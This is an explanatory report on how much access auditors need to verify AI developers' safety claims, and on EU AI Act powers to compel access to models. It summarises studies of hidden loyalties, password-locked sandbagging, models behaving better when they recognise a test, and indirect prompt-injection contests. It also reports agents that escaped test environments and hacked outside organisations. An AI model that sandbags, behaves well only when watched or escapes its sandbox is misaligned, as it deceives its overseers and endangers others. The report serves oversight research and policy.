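Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much auditors gain from seeing inside a model, and whether more queries or more computing power could replace that access. They simulated each audit with a "probe", a small neural network that receives whatever the auditor is allowed to see and learns to produce the verdict. They varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large the probe was, which represented computing power.

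| Task | Models audited | Queries | Parameters in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect when a developer reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies in a language model's replies | Four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

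At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. The next level added the model's raw score or a summary of its word probabilities. Higher levels added the activations of hidden layers (the stages of processing between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output. Goyal and colleagues ran every combination 64 times with different random seeds.

Internal access hardly mattered for estimating the gap between groups. It reduced the average error by 0.01 to 0.03, whereas a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Extra queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe was not too small. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone. With 100 queries and a large probe, an auditor who saw only outputs was already quite accurate.

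Auditors needed access to more than the model's predictions to catch a developer who reports false responses. Goyal and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With predictions alone, probes stayed at about 0.5 however large they were and however many queries they had. Adding the raw score raised that chance by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. Going beyond about 100 queries helped little. Together, these gains brought the average to only about 0.7, so even full access to the activations often left the auditor unsure.

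In lie detection, access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Extra queries helped most when the auditor could not see any hidden layers, but they did not fully make up for the missing access. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of probes with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

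The results also depended on the model. An auditor who saw only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, where extra queries could make up for the layers the auditor could not access. A minimum-access rule based on one model could therefore be wrong for another. The probes' average score also fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, even with full access and the most data. For some kinds, more access or more data lowered the score, perhaps because the probe had overfitted to the lies it was trained on.

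None of the three tasks tested unlearning or resistance to jailbreaks. Auditors had access to activations at most, so they could not fine-tune a model or otherwise change its weights. The study therefore doesn't show whether either kind of claim requires weight access, but it suggests that the need for access depends on whether the outputs contain the answer. If a developer claims that its product refuses 99 per cent of a known type of request, a verifier would probably learn more from extra queries than from the weights. If a developer secretly sent the verifier's queries to a safer model, that would be much harder to detect from outputs alone. The experiment on false responses supports this concern, though it used tiny classifiers rather than language models.

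### Searching for hidden behaviour

Some verifiers will want to know whether a model has a flaw that nobody has described to them. Goyal and colleagues report a 2025 auditing game by Samuel Marks and colleagues in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data found a hidden objective, while a team limited to API access did not. Since the successful team had both, the comparison does not show which it needed.

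A larger experiment gives less support to internal access. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and to avoid confessing to them. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text rather than chat, raised this to 58.0 per cent. The white-box tools, which read or adjusted the model's activations, were less effective than this tool. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but often reduced success on harder ones.

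Sheshadri and colleagues classify the plain-text tool as black-box, but it needs more control over the input than a chat window allows. A verifier who asks for "black-box access" should therefore specify that this includes control over the raw input text. The agent also could not fine-tune the models, so the experiment provides little evidence about the main advantage of having weights.

Knowing what to look for can be as valuable as access. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), neither fixed prompts nor automated conversations uncovered a planted loyalty when the auditors did not know whom it favoured. Even when they knew both the beneficiary and what triggered the behaviour, the results were hard to interpret, because one model without the planted loyalty gave loyal-looking answers 70 per cent of the time.

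Sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test, is a particular problem for verifiers because it makes the model look safer than it is. A developer could cause it by accident through shallow unlearning. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team build five models, two of which hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Without permission to train the models, a second team spent up to 160 person-hours trying to find those two and classified only one of the five correctly. The models had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, which defeated every black-box method. Probes of the models' activations did better but raised false alarms.

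Even when the second team could train the models, it classified only two of the five correctly. But training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so it could not prove that a model had been sandbagging. That matters less to a verifier who needs to know what a model can do. However, abilities locked behind a password may be easier to recover than those of a model that underperforms for its own reasons.

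### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes a good result from black-box testing less convincing. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that measured this effect in OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed the passages in which o3 reasoned about being in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages in other cases, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. They had to edit the model's reasoning to do this, which standard black-box access does not allow.

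Evaluators who only read a model's reasoning can miss signs that it recognises a test. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model's text mentioned that it might be in a test 0.8 per cent of the time, but its activations showed signs of this awareness 6.5 per cent of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the activations linked to test awareness in this model and in Opus 4.6, some forms of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have a tool for suppressing these activations wherever a developer has built one, as well as access to unedited reasoning, activations, fine-tuning and versions with reduced safeguards. Apollo evaluates models for AI companies and so has an interest in deeper access, but Anthropic's experiments show an effect that ordinary queries would have missed.

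The problem is probably growing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which draws on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

A model's ability to detect that it is being tested should distort jailbreak tests less than tests of what it does on its own initiative. A verifier's hostile prompt looks much like an attacker's, and a jailbreak that produces a dangerous answer has succeeded whether or not the model detected the test. Failure to find a jailbreak is harder to interpret, since the model may have refused only because the scenario looked artificial.

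### Substitutes for the weights

Developers can offer fine-tuning through an API, so that the verifier supplies the training data and the weights stay on the developer's servers. This can be enough to break a safeguard. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which as few as ten examples jailbroke GPT-3.5, which outsiders could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. But a developer that runs the training can also screen the data, change the training method or repair the model afterwards, as *TamperBench* explains. These measures should stay on if the claim is that customers cannot remove the safeguards, but not if it is about what a thief could do with the weights. An ordinary fine-tuning API also wouldn't let the verifier rescale the weights directly, as Rosati and colleagues did to attack filtered models. That requires de facto white-box access, in which the verifier can run any procedure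 on the developer's machines.

Developers give up much less by sharing output probabilities than by sharing weights. If a model would give a dangerous one-word answer once in a thousand attempts, a tester who sees only text may never come across it, while one who sees the probabilities can read the risk from a single query. Probabilities aren't foolproof, since the sandbagging models in the auditing game were harder to catch when their builders had trained them to copy a weaker model's probabilities as well as its words. Developers also give up some secrecy by sharing them, because outsiders have used them to work out details of a model's size and architecture, as Charnock and colleagues note.

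Public contests rely on many people making many attempts, instead of on access to weights. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a paper by researchers at the security company Gray Swan AI, Meta and other organisations, reports on a contest in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to plant hostile instructions in material that AI agents would read. They succeeded 8,648 times (about 3 per cent of attempts), and at least once against each of the 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 types of attack and on several families of models. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest, in which more than 500 participants succeeded in every scenario, even though the fixed attacks had succeeded in none.

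A contest like this is a good way to refute a claim that a product cannot be broken, and no participant needs to see the weights. Its success rate counts all attempts, including those of beginners, so a rate of 0.5 per cent does not mean that a determined expert would fail 99.5 per cent of the time. Contests are also unsuitable for testing versions without safeguards, because few developers would want to give hundreds of strangers access to them.

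### The least access for each claim

The table gives the minimum access needed for a meaningful test. "Free fine-tuning" means verifiers choose the data, settings and number of runs. De facto white-box access is enough for this.

| Developer's claim | Least access that can test it | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards survive a stated amount of fine-tuning | Free fine-tuning, including direct changes to the weights | Prompts leave the weights as they are |
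| Customers cannot remove safeguards through the fine-tuning service | The service itself, with its data screening switched on | Only the service shows whether the screening works |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Free fine-tuning, with a control model where possible | A low score may come from suppressed knowledge or sandbagging |
| The model refuses hostile prompts | Many queries with the filters off | With filters on, a block reveals nothing about the model |
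| A filter catches a stated share of attacks | The filter's decision on each attack, preferably with its score | A customer cannot always tell a block from a refusal |
| The product withstands a stated number of hours of attack | The product, an exemption from bans, a version without safeguards for comparison, and the stated hours | A ban or an early deadline ends the test before the claim does |
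| Account bans stop attackers before they succeed | Ordinary accounts unknown to the monitoring staff | Exempt accounts never face the ban |
| The model behaves as well in use as it does in tests | Activations, or the ability to edit the model's reasoning | A model that recognises the test may behave well only there |

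## What can the European Commission compel a developer to open?

A verifier who wants to know whether a model lacks a dangerous ability has to be able to fine-tune it freely. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order developers to allow this. The power covers every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. But the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on these models, has to take several steps before it can demand access. The Commission publishes the current wording of the main provisions online as *Article 91* (requests for information), *Article 92* (evaluations) and *Article 101* (fines).

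### From a question to an access decision

The AI Office starts informally where it can. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with developers a "first tool of choice". The Commission may use its formal powers when these talks are not enough.

The Commission's first formal power, under Article 91, is to request information. It can ask for the documents that the Act obliges a developer to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. A request about an unlearning claim could ask for the developer's own relearning tests and a description of the removed material,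 but it would not let the AI Office run its own tests.

To compel access to a model, the AI Office needs to open an evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it needs one of two grounds. On the compliance ground, it can check whether a developer is meeting its obligations, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. On the systemic-risk ground, it can investigate risks at EU level, but only for a model with systemic risk, the Act's class of most capable general-purpose models.

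An evaluation on the systemic-risk ground may follow a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel must approve an alert, which must give reasons and the relevant facts. Article 92 introduces alerts with the words "in particular", so the AI Office can presumably act without one. The text does not require a request for information before an evaluation on this ground.

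The Commission may then request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusal. Before the request, the AI Office may hold another structured dialogue with the developer, about its internal testing and safeguards.

If the evaluation reveals a breach or a serious systemic risk, the AI Office can use Article 93 to require the developer to fix it. In the most extreme case, it can make the developer withdraw or recall the model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

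### What the 2026 regulation adds

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed rules for evaluations and fines, mentions weights, although Article 92 does not. The Commission adopted the regulation on 20 July, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

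Article 2 of the regulation lists the kinds of access that the Commission can demand:

- access through an API
- internal access
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with the model

The access may include every level that the developer gives its own employees, and the wording allows the Commission to ask for more. The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, and the developer must not impose technical or other constraints that "materially impede" the work.

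A decision that grants employee-level access should cover fine-tuning, even though the list does not name it, because developers' own staff routinely fine-tune models. The regulation does not oblige the developer to hand over a copy of the weights in every case. The Commission could instead ask for de facto white-box access on the developer's machines.

The decision may also set minimum requirements for performance, response time and throughput (how much work the system can handle in a given time). These requirements could decide whether a test is any good. *TamperBench* needed 360 trials per model, and a developer could make that impossible by offering full access on a few slow processors.

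Under the same article, the Commission can make the developer disable any logging that could track its access, "to the extent necessary to ensure the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation process".

The Commission can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 4, it normally chooses them through a call for expressions of interest, and it may keep a standing list. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use the EU's ordinary procurement procedure. Under Article 3, the Commission judges an expert's independence by considering ownership, management, staff or resources shared with a developer, earlier appointments as an evaluator, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols throughout the appointment. The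 developer can object to an expert in writing but has no veto.

Only the Commission can request access under Article 92. A university researcher who doubts an unlearning claim cannot apply for it, although EU law on online platforms gives researchers a procedure for requesting data. Academics can respond to a call for experts, and according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, most of the panel's members work in academia. But an appointed expert works on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission chooses the model and the question.

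### An invented case about virology

Suppose a developer releases a model with systemic risk and announces that it has removed the model's knowledge of virology. The developer's evidence is the model's low score on a multiple-choice exam. The AI Office suspects that the knowledge is still in the weights and that a little fine-tuning would bring it back.

The AI Office can evaluate a model over a doubtful public announcement only if it connects the doubt to a legal duty or a systemic risk. That is fairly easy here, because Article 55 of the Act obliges developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks. If a developer relies on unlearning to keep its model from helping someone make a biological weapon, and its claim about the unlearning is false, the safeguard is weaker than the developer's documents state.

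The compliance ground fits this case best. The AI Office would begin with a request for information, which it needs anyway to find out what versions of the model exist and what material the developer used for unlearning. If the developer sends only exam scores, the AI Office can argue that the information is insufficient, since the knowledge may be suppressed rather than removed. Thorough relearning tests with a good control would make an evaluation harder to justify, though the AI Office could still object that the developer chose and ran the tests.

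The systemic-risk ground would be quicker, and the AI Office might prefer it if the scientific panel had issued an alert. The Office would then have to explain why the suspected knowledge creates a risk at EU level. That is probably not difficult for knowledge that helps people make dangerous viruses, but it would be difficult for most other subjects.

If the model were not in the systemic-risk class, only the compliance ground would be available, and the Article 55 duty to reduce systemic risks would not apply. The AI Office might then struggle to find an obligation that a false unlearning claim breached. It could still ask the developer about the claim in a request for information. If the developer repeated the false claim in its reply, knowingly or through negligence, it could be fined for supplying incorrect information.

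The table shows what an access decision would have to contain under Article 92 and the regulation, with invented details for this case.

| Required content | In the virology case |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | The compliance ground in Article 92, together with the duty to mitigate systemic risks in Article 55 |
| Purpose and reasons | To find out whether fine-tuning restores virology knowledge, which the developer's exam scores do not show |
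| Technical means and tools | Free fine-tuning on the developer's servers, including direct changes to the weights |
| Components | The weights of the released model and of the version from before unlearning, both without input and output filters |
| Conditions | The developer does not see or record the testers' exam questions or training data |
| Time limit | Access within two weeks, lasting for two months |
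| Fines for refusal | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

The Commission could add a minimum amount of computing power, enough for several hundred fine-tuning runs.

The developer would probably contest access to the version from before unlearning. Article 92 gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and the developer could argue that an earlier version is a different model which it never put on the market. The Commission could answer that the regulation entitles it to all elements of the model needed for the evaluation, and that the developer's employees can use the earlier version. Both arguments are plausible, so the Commission should name each version in its decision and explain why the test requires it.

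The documents the developer used for unlearning are not part of the model either, but the AI Office could ask for them under Article 91. A control model would be harder to get, because Article 92 and the regulation oblige a developer to give access to what it has, and neither mentions a duty to train a new model. Unless the developer had already trained a version without virology, the experts would have to use a cheaper control, such as a set of invented facts.

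The regulation also does not define what result would count as a failure. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that access is necessary, but that developers still partly define the standards the AI Office enforces. For example, they choose what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. In the virology case, if the developer's claim did not specify how much fine-tuning the removal should withstand, the AI Office would have to choose a figure and defend it.

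### What happens if the developer refuses?

Under Article 92 the Commission depends on the developer to provide access to the weights and has no power to take them by force. The main sanction is a fine under Article 101 for intentionally or negligently failing to give access. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could therefore be fined up to 600 million, and the 15 million ceiling applies to any company with a turnover below 500 million. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent for refusing access, but the official text contains no separate ceiling for this.

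The maximum fine for refusing access is the same as for breaking the Act's other rules, so a developer does not reduce its maximum fine by hiding a bad result. It might still refuse if it expected the result to cost it more in lost customers than the fine would.

The rules do not set a clear daily penalty for a developer that keeps refusing. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, pointed out that the Act and the draft regulation both mention periodic penalty payments, but neither specifies when the Commission can impose them or how large they can be. The final regulation does not specify this either.

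Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each new step in the investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

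In urgent cases the Commission can act before this procedure finishes. Article 5 of the regulation allows it to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission needs a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination. For a developer about to launch a product, such an order may be a bigger threat than a fine several years later.

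### The dispute over the draft

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The access list drew some of the strongest objections. CCIA Europe (2026), an association of computer, communications and internet companies, called the proposed access "unlimited" and "clearly disproportionate". It wanted the Commission to prefer API access and use deeper access only as a last resort. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the Commission to remove weights, source code and employee-level access from the list.

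BSA argued that weight access goes far beyond what a regulator needs, because it lets the regulator fine-tune and repurpose the model. But fine-tuning is how a regulator would test an unlearning claim. BSA also argued that the AI Office could fully achieve its aims through controlled API access, joint testing protocols or secure environments in which the developer keeps custody of the weights. An ordinary API would not be enough for the virology case. A secure environment could be, if testers were free to run any procedure in it, and the final regulation allows the Commission to choose this arrangement.

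Uuk, who wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, defended the list. He cited METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3. METR, which tests AI models, warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging" and that it lacked information needed to interpret the results. Uuk also expected an explicit list to reduce the risk of long court battles over what the Commission can demand.

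The Commission seems to have the better case for compelling access to weights, but the Court of Justice has not ruled on it. The AI Act names only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". A developer could therefore argue, as CCIA Europe did in its objection to interim measures, that an implementing regulation cannot extend the powers in the law it implements. But BSA calls the Act's wording "deliberately open-ended", and it would be odd if it covered source code but excluded the weights, without which nobody can run the model.

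Both associations also warned about trade secrets. BSA noted that EU law protects weights as proprietary assets, and it feared that demands from the Commission would set a precedent for governments with weaker security or less respect for the rule of law. A developer that had already complied with the Commission might find it harder to refuse those governments, though they can make such demands without a precedent.

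The two sides disagreed most clearly about the logging rule. The draft allowed the Commission to make a developer "disable and remove" logging that could track the Commission's access. Uuk welcomed this, because a developer that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them. CCIA Europe replied that the rule conflicts with Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to maintain adequate cybersecurity, and that security staff need logs for this. BSA added that without logs a developer cannot check whether testers used their access only for the stated purpose. It proposed a logging protocol that both sides would agree on.

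Both concerns are reasonable, and they mostly involve different records. For the virology test to be valid, the developer should not see the questions or the fine-tuning data. To detect theft, it needs to know who connected to its servers and how much data left them. The Commission can have logging disabled only as far as the evaluation requires, so it could stop the developer from recording the content of the tests while leaving security logging on. The regulation does not guarantee that the Commission will separate the two this way.

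The industry group CCIA Europe and Uuk of the Future of Life Institute both wanted stricter rules for the experts, but for different reasons. CCIA Europe worried about leaks to competitors. It asked for mandatory security checks, a duty to delete data after the appointment, and a formal way for developers to object. It also disliked having one expert evaluate several rival companies. Uuk worried that experts would be too close to the developers. He pointed out that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and he proposed a 12-month ban on joining a developer after an evaluation. Because qualified evaluators are so scarce, he would have let people come straight from developers until August 2028.

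### What changed in the final text

PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describe the draft in enough detail to compare it with the regulation the Commission adopted in July.

| Subject | March draft | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, source code and hosting infrastructure | On the list | Still on the list |
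| Employee-level access | "All levels of access granted to employees" | The same, but "not limited to" those levels |
| Link to the purpose of the evaluation | No necessity test, according to BSA | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Logging | "Disable and remove" | "Disable" |
| Developer's objection to an expert | No formal way to object, according to CCIA Europe | Written observations, which can lead to the expert's dismissal |
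| Expert's declaration of interests | None, according to Uuk | Mandatory |
| Expert's security protocols | The Commission takes them into account | The Commission takes them into account and assesses them |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

The Commission made some concessions on procedure but kept the access that industry had opposed. The final wording on employee-level access is arguably broader than the draft's. The Commission dropped "and remove" from the logging rule, so a developer can probably leave its logging software in place and switch it back on after the evaluation.

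Neither side got everything it wanted on experts. An objection leads to an expert's dismissal only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. The regulation contains no explicit duty to delete data and no ban on experts working for a developer afterwards. The structured dialogue, which BSA wanted to make compulsory before any access request, is still optional.

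Uuk had also asked the Commission to state explicitly that its powers cover versions of a model without safeguards. The final text does not include this statement, so the developer in the virology case could dispute whether the Commission's powers cover such versions.

### Confidentiality

Article 78 of the Act (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*) requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. The regulation extends this duty to appointed experts. Article 78 is therefore no reason to refuse access, since it sets out how authorities must treat the secrets they obtain.

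Its second paragraph, in the version published by activeMind.legal, lets authorities request "only data that is strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the Act never defines this standard and that it sets too high a threshold for regulators. The post treats the standard as a test for disclosing information, whereas the provision restricts what authorities may request. The criticism is still relevant, because a developer could use the vague wording to contest an access decision.

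Whether weights are strictly necessary depends on the claim being checked. The AI Office would have trouble justifying a demand for weights to check a refusal rate, which it can measure with queries. It would have a much stronger justification in the virology case, because the test requires fine-tuning. Even then, demanding a copy of the weights for the Commission's own computers would be harder to justify if the developer offered free fine-tuning on its servers.

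The confidentiality rules also affect who learns the result. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how the Act sends sensitive information to narrow audiences under confidentiality instead of to the public. Uuk asked for a duty to publish redacted summaries of evaluations, but the regulation does not include one. The AI Office could therefore find that an unlearning claim was false and require the developer to fix the model without telling the public what the test showed.

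The testers also have material to keep secret, such as their test questions. If the Commission moves towards a fine, it has to give the developer every document that its preliminary findings mention, with confidential parts removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the developer can usually see the full file, but they may not pass it on. The Commission would have to make sure that the test questions did not reach the developer's staff this way, or it could not use them again.

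### Trade agreements and export controls

Some trade agreements prohibit governments from demanding the source code of foreign companies' software, usually with exceptions for regulators. The press article *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* describes how these clauses influenced the AI Act. It discusses internal Commission documents that Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, obtained through a freedom of information request. The documents show that the Commission's trade department made several requests about the draft Act, and that a digital trade agreement led to narrower access to source code for authorities and outside auditors.

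The documents concern the drafting of the Act, and the adopted Article 92 still mentions source code. A developer from a country with such an agreement might nevertheless cite the agreement against an access decision. The argument would be weaker for weights than for source code, because programmers don't write weights and a clause that mentions only source code may not cover them. The exceptions for regulators might also apply. The outcome would depend on the agreement's wording.

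A developer's home country could also restrict the export of weights. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation makes an exception for this, so a developer could face a fine in the EU for refusing access and a penalty at home for giving it. The weights would not have to cross a border if the experts worked on the developer's servers, but this might not fully solve the problem, because some export rules treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export. The Commission could reduce the risk by setting a deadline that leaves time to get an export licence, but a government that wanted to block an evaluation could withhold the licence.

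### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the subjects included protection against model theft, monitoring of models after release, and how much access developers give to outside evaluators. Euractiv adds that if a developer does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and can impose a fine if the developer does not answer that one either.

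In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in the summer in which AI agents from both companies escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), but none of these questions is about an unlearning claim.

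The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

No access decision under Article 92 is public as of 6 December 2026. The spokesperson's statement indicates that the Commission has not made one in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The regulation does not require publication, so the Commission could have made one about another developer without announcing it, but there is no sign of this. A formal investigation would not automatically involve access to weights, and the Commission can demand access without opening one. If it finds the two companies' replies insufficient,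 it can already demand access on the compliance ground.

In an open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about their own evaluations.

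Testing capacity is a practical limit on the new powers. In May 2026 Christoph described the unit responsible for models with systemic risk as small, and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cited a report by Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. But a relearning test on a frontier model would need a team of specialists and a lot of computing power.

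The OpenAI and Anthropic cases may also settle how early the Commission can act. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). Lawyers quoted in October argued that this exclusion covers the summer's incidents because they happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

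Under the broad reading of the exemption, the AI Office could not demand the weights to check an unlearning claim until the model was on sale. Some of the Act's duties do begin earlier, such as notifying the Commission when a company knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. The regulation's interim measures, which can keep a model off the market, also suggest that the Commission expects to act before release in some cases. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a developer has a serious legal argument for keeping its weights closed before launch.

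## What access does the EU code of practice promise outside evaluators?

The Commission may be unable to demand a model's weights before the model goes on sale. But several leading developers have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in which they promise to let outsiders test their models before release. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025.

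The code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

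### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 organisations that had signed the whole code by August 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and Moonshot are not on the list. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that Meta had announced it would not sign.

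The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. CSET probably overstates this benefit by calling it a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the code also complies with the Act. The code's objectives, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

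Companies that have not signed the code must still obey the Act, but they can show compliance through "other appropriate methods", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. None of these duties expressly involves outsiders, so Meta could argue that thorough in-house testing is enough. The AI Office would probably disagree. It calls outside evaluators a "key element" of assessing and reducing systemic risks under Article 55 in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Mätzler also reads the first requests for information as a sign that the Office expects non-signatories to comply with the code's three chapters in another way.

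### When outsiders must test a model

The EU code of practice's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, requires signatories to complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They must repeat it if their reasons for considering the model safe no longer hold, and usually every six months for their most capable models. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model as part of this assessment, alongside the company's own team, unless one of two exemptions applies.

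The requirement applies to each systemic risk separately. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. A company that hires outside experts to test a model's hacking ability still needs someone to test the model's knowledge of biology.

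A separate provision, Measure 3.5, covers testing after release. The two sets of rules differ in several ways.

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Includes the version with the fewest safeguards | The most capable version on the market, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards |
| Signals from inside the model | Activations, gradients, logits (raw scores for each possible next word) and reasoning text, "as appropriate" | Reasoning text, if available |
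| Information | System prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate | None listed |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods | No period given |
| Form of access | Not specified | API, on-site access, hardware supplied by the developer, or public release of the weights |
| Exemptions | A similarly safe model, or no qualified evaluator appointed | A similarly safe model |

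Before release, evaluators must also have enough computing power to run tests in parallel and repeat them. The developer must provide engineering support, including help with software bugs or refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their permission. After release, it must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings for at most 30 business days.

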